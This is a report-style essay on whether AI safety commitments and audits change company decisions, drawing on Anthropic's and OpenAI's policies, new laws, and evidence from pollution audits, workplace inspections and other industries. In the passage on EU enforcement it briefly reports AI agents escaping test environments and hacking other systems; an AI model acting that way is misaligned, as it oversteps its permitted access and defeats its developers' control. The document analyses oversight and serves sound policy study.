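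Critics mostly object that Anthropic had presented the promise as firm. The old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. But in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

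Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a model powerful enough to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are under control. In this second situation, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

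Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for changing the policy, and a pause might matter a great deal in such a race.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above that high threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review will check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

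Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. But they argue that breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, so dropping it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting.

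The earlier policy apparently did change some of Anthropic's work. The company says it developed better software for blocking dangerous requests so that it could meet the policy's third safety level, which it activated for relevant models in May 2025. It also says it could introduce these protections at a reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's own account, but it identifies a specific safeguard and the rule that led to it.

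Like Anthropic, OpenAI has accepted manageable safeguards and delays, but neither company has shown that it would accept a long pause while competitors overtook it. Anthropic says it had not yet faced that choice when it changed its policy, so no one knows whether it would have kept its earlier promise.

### The limits on military use that Anthropic kept

Anthropic has kept another restriction despite serious consequences for the company. It sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one.

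The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

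Google deleted its ban on weapons work when it revised its principles, whereas Anthropic kept its limits after the government penalised it. Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that a company's stated restriction can affect its decisions. Its limits were specific enough for the company and the government to know what was in dispute, but Google's ban was specific too, so precise wording can't fully explain why Anthropic kept its limits.

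Anthropic's limits on military use are separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks. They also restrict what a customer may do, while a pause would stop Anthropic from developing its own technology. A company may be more willing to lose a customer than to fall behind its competitors. If another developer accepts the government's terms, Anthropic's refusal may do little to change how the military uses AI.

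### What the law has added

New laws have made parts of these frameworks compulsory. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund write that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these rules. This supports the argument that voluntary principles can matter by shaping later law. The link is fairly direct, since legislators now require a kind of document that companies invented. But a law based on what the leading companies already did may not require them to do much more.

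So far, the clearest effect is on what companies publish. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate document. Companies can therefore change their voluntary promises without changing the documents they write for regulators.

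The laws may also be partly responsible for disclosures that look voluntary. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports contain broadly the same information as the reports that California and the EU expect from developers. Anthropic might have published its reports without these laws, but the laws would have required it to prepare much of the material anyway.

Governments can also intervene in a release directly. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, customer by customer, because of security concerns. This pressure came from a government request about one model rather than from a threshold in OpenAI's framework.

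Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the formal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). OpenAI tightened its security that month, but gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as its reasons.

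The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time against Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose decisions are best documented. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not penalise a company for an accident during testing, although it could still penalise the company for what it sells. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level.

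## What trials and field studies of audits show in other industries

Neither the face recognition companies that Buolamwini and Gebru tested nor the employers covered by New York City's hiring law were selected at random, so it is hard to separate the effects of those audits from everything else that was happening to the companies. Other industries have had compulsory audits and inspections for decades. In a few cases, researchers have assigned them at random, or compared inspected sites with similar uninspected ones, and then measured pollution or injuries.

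### How polluters in Gujarat chose their auditors

The most thorough test of auditor independence took place in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chooses and pays a certified auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The auditor then sends a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

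A plant could look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. This was true even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review.

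### What the trial changed

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, at a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees |
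| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earn 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings match the re-checks |

The engineers came from colleges that never audited these plants. They measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Towards the end of the trial, they also made surprise visits to some plants audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare how truthful the auditors were in each group.

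The re-checks revealed widespread false reporting under the usual system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without standing out.

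Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What happened to the pollution

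About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were real because the plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very high. Even so, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

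The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the plant was at more than ten times the limit. A truthful report was therefore a serious threat only to a very dirty plant. If the regulator had punished nobody, the same reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

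### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system had random assignment, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy, so the comparison shows only their combined effect. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee but never re-checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Re-checks would achieve less if plants could choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take samples if the fee didn't cover the cost.

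Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed roughly flat. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, and they had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were. Some auditors may have become more careful just because they now knew their accuracy was being checked.

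Re-checks alone may also have improved auditing. Auditors working under the usual system became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants, probably because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

The trial is therefore much better evidence for the whole package than for the popular proposal that someone other than the client should pay the auditor. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers doing the re-checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

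### Random inspections of workplaces

Inspectors from a public agency don't depend on the site's owner for their next job, and some can issue fines. But their effect is hard to measure. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that many workplace safety inspections in the United States follow an accident or complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to be more dangerous than others, so a simple comparison between the two could make inspections look useless or even harmful.

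California's safety regulator randomly selected workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

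Despite its title, this study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample, so they compared the selected workplaces with others in the same industry and region, rather than with those in the same draw. A US government review, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. It accepted that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

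The same team then studied a federal programme that did select workplaces at random. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when an office couldn't inspect them all, OSHA's software randomly chose which ones it would visit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, and an actual inspection reduced them by about 4%, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

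The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, estimating that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. It covers an extra year, which may explain part of the difference. Arnold Ventures also calls the 4% figure conservative, because within the next three years OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen.

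*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' article in The Regulatory Review, gives the federal 9% alongside California's 9.4%. Someone who read only that article would think the second study had reproduced the first almost exactly. The 3–4% result is harder to dismiss because the researchers had committed to that analysis before they knew how it would turn out.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list with workplaces just below it. These should be very similar apart from their chance of an inspection. They estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by about 20% at workplaces near the cutoff. But they found no significant effect when they used only the survey data collected in 2007, and neither did an earlier report based on that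 year. The studies mostly agree that inspections reduce injuries, but their estimates range from a few per cent to a fifth.

The risk of an inspection alone had no such effect. An appendix to Johnson and colleagues' study examines workplaces that were on an inspection list but were not selected for a visit. Those just above the cutoff had been much more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but they had no fewer injuries the next year. However, OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, so managers had little reason to respond. A test of Brundage and colleagues' argument that AI companies will fix problems before an expected audit would need companies that knew an audit was likely.

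### Voluntary codes in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembled many AI ethics frameworks. The industry's main trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice.

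The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes let each company decide what results to aim for. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

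King and Lenox first compared members of the programme with non-members and found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. This could reflect the kind of company that joined. The programme would look worse than it was if companies with serious pollution problems joined to learn from others, and better if companies already planning to clean up joined for the publicity. King and Lenox therefore also ran an analysis that removed fixed differences between companies and relied on changes in membership. They found no significant effect, but few plants changed membership status, so the analysis could have missed a modest one.

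Gamper-Rabindran and Finger returned to the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To deal with self-selection, they looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, because it has to make some of the improvements anyway. But that pressure doesn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

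Plants owned by members did not become cleaner relative to comparable plants. In several of the analyses, their air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the number of employees, was 7–9% higher. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so membership would have cancelled out roughly a year of reductions.

The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the company's other plants. If it did, the Louisiana plant might improve because of the work in New Jersey, and Responsible Care would look more effective than it was. Such an error can't easily explain why the researchers found no benefit.

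Both studies cover the period before 2002, when the programme had no outside certification. They are good evidence against a voluntary code that has neither outside checks nor penalties, but they can't show which of the two would have made the code work.

### Certification under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a company needs an outside auditor to confirm that it has a system for managing its environmental effects, but the standard does not set a maximum level of pollution. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Duflo and colleagues point out.

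Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They adjusted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and modelled its decision to seek certification. Their result is more encouraging than the findings on Responsible Care, but it depends on how well the model captured the differences between facilities that sought certification and those that didn't.

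ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but outside auditors may not be the reason. The studies covered different companies, and the two programmes differed in many other ways. The role of outside auditors is relevant to AI because ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, uses the same certification model as ISO 14001.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

A procedure that works in a few carefully chosen places may do much less when a government requires it everywhere. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the operating team, such as confirming the patient's identity. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and compared patients before and after. *Surgical checklists*, an article on how staff use the checklist, reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. The death rate fell from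 1.5% to 0.8%.

Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, then adopted surgical checklists, and the province required each hospital to report publicly how often it used them. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect an improvement like the original one, which would have brought the death rate below 0.4%. The surgeon Lucian Leape, who defended the checklist, argued in an editorial that it had probably failed in Ontario because staff had not really used it. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon present.

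Leape's explanation is plausible, but if a checklist counts as "really used" only when patients do better, no result could show that it doesn't work. The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time would have looked like effects of the checklist. The Ontario study had the same weakness, and it covered only a few months at each hospital, which may have been too short for staff to change how they worked together.

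Later results are mixed. A review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. A British study of 965 orthopaedic patients found slightly fewer deaths and complications, but both differences could have been due to chance. An American study combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but they didn't fall significantly after any of the six other kinds of surgery, and the overall death rate didn't improve. With so many comparisons, one good result is weak evidence that the combination worked.

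The Ontario study shows the risk of judging AI assurance by the number of completed forms. The province had nearly complete data on use of the checklist, but those data could not be used to predict whether patients would benefit. The count of completed risk assessments in New South Wales has the same limitation.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI audits, because employers in New York City also choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools. In Gujarat, certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent widespread false reporting. Similar rules would probably not be enough to keep every AI auditor honest.

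But the Gujarat experiment doesn't show how often AI auditors mislead anyone. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may matter more in markets with a few large audit firms, though they add that it has not been enough in American finance. They also suggest that randomly assigning auditors for a single year may be a poor choice where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. An auditor of a large AI developer could easily spend months learning how its systems work.

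Re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, and two competent engineers who sampled the same chimney should have obtained similar readings. But two honest auditors of a hiring tool could calculate different impact ratios if one used last year's applicants and the other pooled data from several employers. Paying them to agree might encourage both to use the most conventional method, even if it missed the problem. Re-checks would work better for narrow measurements, such as a face recognition system's error rate on a fixed set of photographs.

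AI systems also change faster than most factories. An engineer could return to the same chimney after ten days, but a developer might have updated its model by then. If a second auditor found a different error rate, it would be hard to tell whether the first auditor had been careless or the system had changed.

People also disagree more about what counts as an improvement to an AI system. Few would object to less toxic waste or fewer injured workers, though some might argue about the cost. A change to the benefits department's fraud model could protect honest claimants with irregular earnings but miss more fraud, or move the false accusations to another group. A trial could measure these effects but couldn't show which mattered most.

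Enforcement matters in both settings. The owners of Gujarat's dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, but New York City has barely enforced its hiring law. If a trial made the city's bias audits more accurate but left enforcement unchanged, the hiring tools might well stay the same.

The number of organisations also limits what researchers can test. The Gujarat trial included 473 plants, and the lottery for federal inspections covered more than 13,000 workplaces. Enough employers use hiring tools for a similar experiment, and perhaps enough government agencies use automated systems. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so even with a perfectly run lottery among them, researchers could detect only a very large effect.

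## Design features that could make AI assurance change decisions

Nobody has run an experiment like the Gujarat trial on AI audits, so anyone designing such an audit has to combine evidence from other industries with what has gone wrong in AI schemes so far. Eight features look promising on that evidence, though each has a drawback and most work better together.

### What the auditor examines

An organisation that chooses the scope of its own assessment can leave out whatever it expects to fail. Four agencies in New South Wales listed in their registers only the AI they had already assessed, and most of the New York employers who replied to researchers said the hiring law didn't cover them. Nobody has measured how much it helps when an outsider sets the scope, and an outsider may waste time on harmless systems. One compromise is to pick some of the systems at random from purchasing records,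 which the organisation keeps for other purposes.

An audit also needs a result that counts as failure. Revenue NSW tested its vulnerability model regularly but had never set a minimum accuracy. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue that criteria should be public and specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous verdict. They work for a company that carries out such audits, so they have both experience of the subject and an interest in it. The evidence for pass marks is mostly indirect and comes from cases such as Gujarat's legal limits on pollution. A pass mark can encourage companies to improve only what the auditor measures.

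Even with a clear pass mark, someone has to decide how sure the auditor must be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test in which one side bears the burden of proof. Suppose the benefits department may wrongly flag at most 3% of honest claimants with irregular earnings, and its model flags 5%. If the auditor checks 100 of these claimants and must be 95% confident of a breach, the model will fail the audit about 23% of the time. With 1,000 claimants, it will fail about 94% of the time.

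The law could instead make the department prove, with the same confidence, that the model is within the limit. With 100 claimants, the model would pass only if it wrongly flagged none of them, and a model with a 5% error rate would almost never do that. But a model with an error rate of only 1% would also fail nearly two times in three. Small samples therefore favour whichever side doesn't have to prove its case.

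The auditor's access to the system limits what the audit can find. Cen and Alur think auditors should at least have "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. The Gender Shades researchers found large errors this way without seeing any company's code. But auditors can't tell from outputs alone whether a developer followed good practice, and they learn little about how well it protects its model from theft. Deeper access increases the risk of leaking secrets, and the case for it rests mainly on argument and auditors' complaints about missing data, not on trials.

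### What happens after the audit

The best-supported feature is an auditor whom the client can't choose or dismiss. The evidence comes from the Gujarat trial, which tested this feature together with re-checks and bonuses. A new auditor every year would have too little time to learn a complicated AI system, so a fixed term of several years that the client can't end or renew might work better.

An approval gate holds a project until someone approves it, so the project can't launch simply because nobody stopped it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing before release can stop a launch, but this is a single case, and the company controlled its own gate. Gates also delay good systems, and an assessor who holds up an expensive project will face growing pressure to approve it.

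A less demanding alternative is to require the organisation to act on each finding by a set date or explain why it hasn't. Agencies in New South Wales are supposed to record their reasons when they reject the review committee's advice. The evidence that this changes anything is weak, since nobody has published how often they reject it or why. Organisations would probably put more thought into an explanation that went to the official who decides the project's next budget than into one that was only filed.

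Publication lets customers, journalists and courts respond to an audit. The evidence that it changes what companies do is fairly good when outsiders run the test and name the companies, as in Gender Shades. The evidence is weaker when companies publish audits of themselves, because New York employers with poor results had a reason to hide them. Lam and colleagues note that most AI audits remain unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements. If auditors had to file their reports in a public register, clients couldn't suppress them, but clients might then avoid audits that weren't mandatory.

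Finally, a system may need reassessment when it changes or when it is used on a different group of people. The reported fall in the accuracy of Revenue NSW's model illustrates the need, but no study shows how much reassessment helps. Frequent reassessment is expensive, and if every update triggers a new audit, developers may postpone updates that would make the system safer.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

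Several of these features work by making a violation more likely to cost the company money. A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when

cost of complying < chance of detection × (fine + other losses).

The other losses include cancelled contracts, lawsuits and customers who leave. Suppose compliance costs a company €180,000, the fine for a violation is €1 million, and exposure would cost it another €3 million in lost business. The table shows what the company can expect to lose by ignoring the rule.

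| Policy | Chance of detection | Fine | Other losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | €1 million | €3 million | €80,000 |
| Double the fine | 2% | €2 million | €3 million | €100,000 |
| Double detection | 4% | €1 million | €3 million | €160,000 |
| Raise the fine sevenfold | 2% | €7 million | €3 million | €200,000 |
| Raise detection two and a half times | 5% | €1 million | €3 million | €200,000 |

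A company that is caught loses the other €3 million as well as the fine, so in this example a much smaller proportional increase in the chance of detection than in the fine would make compliance worthwhile. If the fine were the only loss, doubling either would have the same effect. The effect of fines is also limited by what a company can pay, since one with assets of €5 million can't pay €7 million.

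Large maximum fines can therefore deter less than their size suggests. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, put the maximum fine for a large company that breaches a provider's duties under the EU AI Act at 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. If the chance of paying it is one in 500, the expected fine is €120,000, which is less than the hypothetical cost of compliance.

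The accuracy of inspections also affects whether companies comply. Suppose inspectors catch 5% of violators but also wrongly penalise 1% of companies that comply. Compliance then reduces the risk of a penalty by only four percentage points, which is worth €160,000, and the company is better off breaking the rule. Paperwork can also weaken the incentive to comply. If a €20,000 set of documents cuts a violator's chance of detection from 5% to 1%, the violation costs €60,000 in total, and the company will buy the documents instead of fixing the system.

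Real organisations are less calculating than this. Managers may not know the chance of an inspection, and some will comply because they think the rule is right. Fines also work poorly on a government department, which pays them with public money. For the benefits department, making its funding conditional on assurance would probably be more effective.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures organisations use to govern their AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. The standard requires organisations to assess their AI risks and the impact of systems that could seriously affect people.

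An organisation can therefore earn a certificate for having a sound process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A certificate for the benefits department would show that the department had a procedure for finding and treating risks, but not that its model flagged an acceptable number of honest claimants.

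The applicant also has much control over the scope. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an international group working on AI standards, advises that a single department can count as the organisation, and that a new business may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operating. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that its certification covered four services. AWS's first yearly audit produced no findings, which is reassuring about its procedures but doesn't measure how often the four services make mistakes.

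Of the eight features, ISO 42001 does best on reassessment, because of its yearly audits, and on criteria, although these concern management rather than performance. It has no gate of its own, but a customer can create one by buying only from certified suppliers. Certifiers face some checks, since ISO (2025) has published a standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, accredits certification bodies. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system.

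No study seems to compare the error rates or harms of certified and uncertified organisations' systems. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites research suggesting that the standard can improve organisational practices, which is a claim about what organisations do. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how one British company implemented the standard by mapping its requirements onto existing management systems, including one for information security, and choosing measures for monitoring its AI assistant. That work is useful, but one company's account of its own preparations can't show what the standard achieved.

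*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the certificate can still serve as evidence of due care when someone sues for negligence. This gives companies a reason to obtain one, and perhaps to follow the procedures, but the certificate could also protect a company that had good procedures and a bad product.

### The EU's assessments of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and decisions about public benefits, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that for seven of the eight areas on the law's main list, providers assess themselves without an outside body.

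Biometrics, which includes some face recognition, is the exception. A provider that has fully applied officially recognised standards can either assess itself or use a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. It can normally choose which one, so it could look for a lenient assessor. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does the assessment instead. High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers follows the assessment rules for those products.

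Even if a system's use is on the list, its provider can also exempt it from the rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk. The provider must register the system and document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

These duties are not yet in force, so there is no evidence on whether the assessments change systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

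The transition rules may weaken the assessment requirement in its first few years. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This avoids disrupting products already in use, but it also gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when a change would make the system fairer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits department that launched its model in 2027 could therefore have about three years before the rules applied.

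The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments. A shortage of notified bodies could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it worked badly.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government is trying to increase the supply of competent assessors. It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the companies they work for. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two. Best practice is still changing, and certifying a method now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

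techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported that a group of professional and industry bodies launched in June 2026. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, a description of the skills they need and a study of what information they require from clients. The government has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

Better training would help an honest assessor find more problems, and agreed expectations about information could improve assessors' access to it. But under the plan, clients can still choose their assessor, and nobody has to commission an assessment or act on it. A code of ethics for assessors may have the same weakness as the codes for developers if nobody enforces it.

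### Two proposals for outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal covers more of the eight features than any of these schemes. It would have auditors examine a whole AI company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors could set their own measures and have access to model internals, staff and decision records. To protect secrets, some auditors might read sensitive material only at the company's offices.

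Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the result. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a determined company could probably still mislead its auditors.

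The proposal also includes rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and a body that can revoke auditors' accreditation. On payment, it recommends only urgently exploring alternatives to auditors depending financially on the companies they audit. It would use insurance and government purchasing to press developers to take part, but these could act as gates only for developers that need the insurance or the contract. Some of the contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they know the practical problems but could also gain from more auditing.

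In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University created a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from executives to affected communities, a rubric for judging both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. They tested these on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts.

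Kim and colleagues found early signs that the method was usable in both settings and could identify problems specific to each system. That is encouraging, but they applied the method themselves, and to only two systems, so their results don't show how it would perform when used by a rushed commercial auditor. They acknowledge that larger and longer studies are needed. Such studies would need to record whether the organisation acted on the recommendations.

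Kim and colleagues associate audits with punishment and compliance, and want assurance to help a team improve its system while changes are still easy to make. Staff may be more candid with an assessor who is there to help. But a voluntary assessment by an outsider cannot block a release or impose a penalty, so it is likely to work best for organisations that already want to improve.

### Objections to assurance

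Cost is the most common worry for small companies. In a 2021 survey cited by the UK government, certification under Common Criteria, a security scheme for technology products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the expense. A large company can spread that cost over many more customers. The EU has responded with simpler documentation and adjusted penalty caps for smaller companies, now including some with up to 749 employees. This is sensible when a small company's product can do little damage, but a company with 20 employees could supply the model that scores every benefit claim in a country. It would be safer to base the duties on what the system does than on how many people the company employs.

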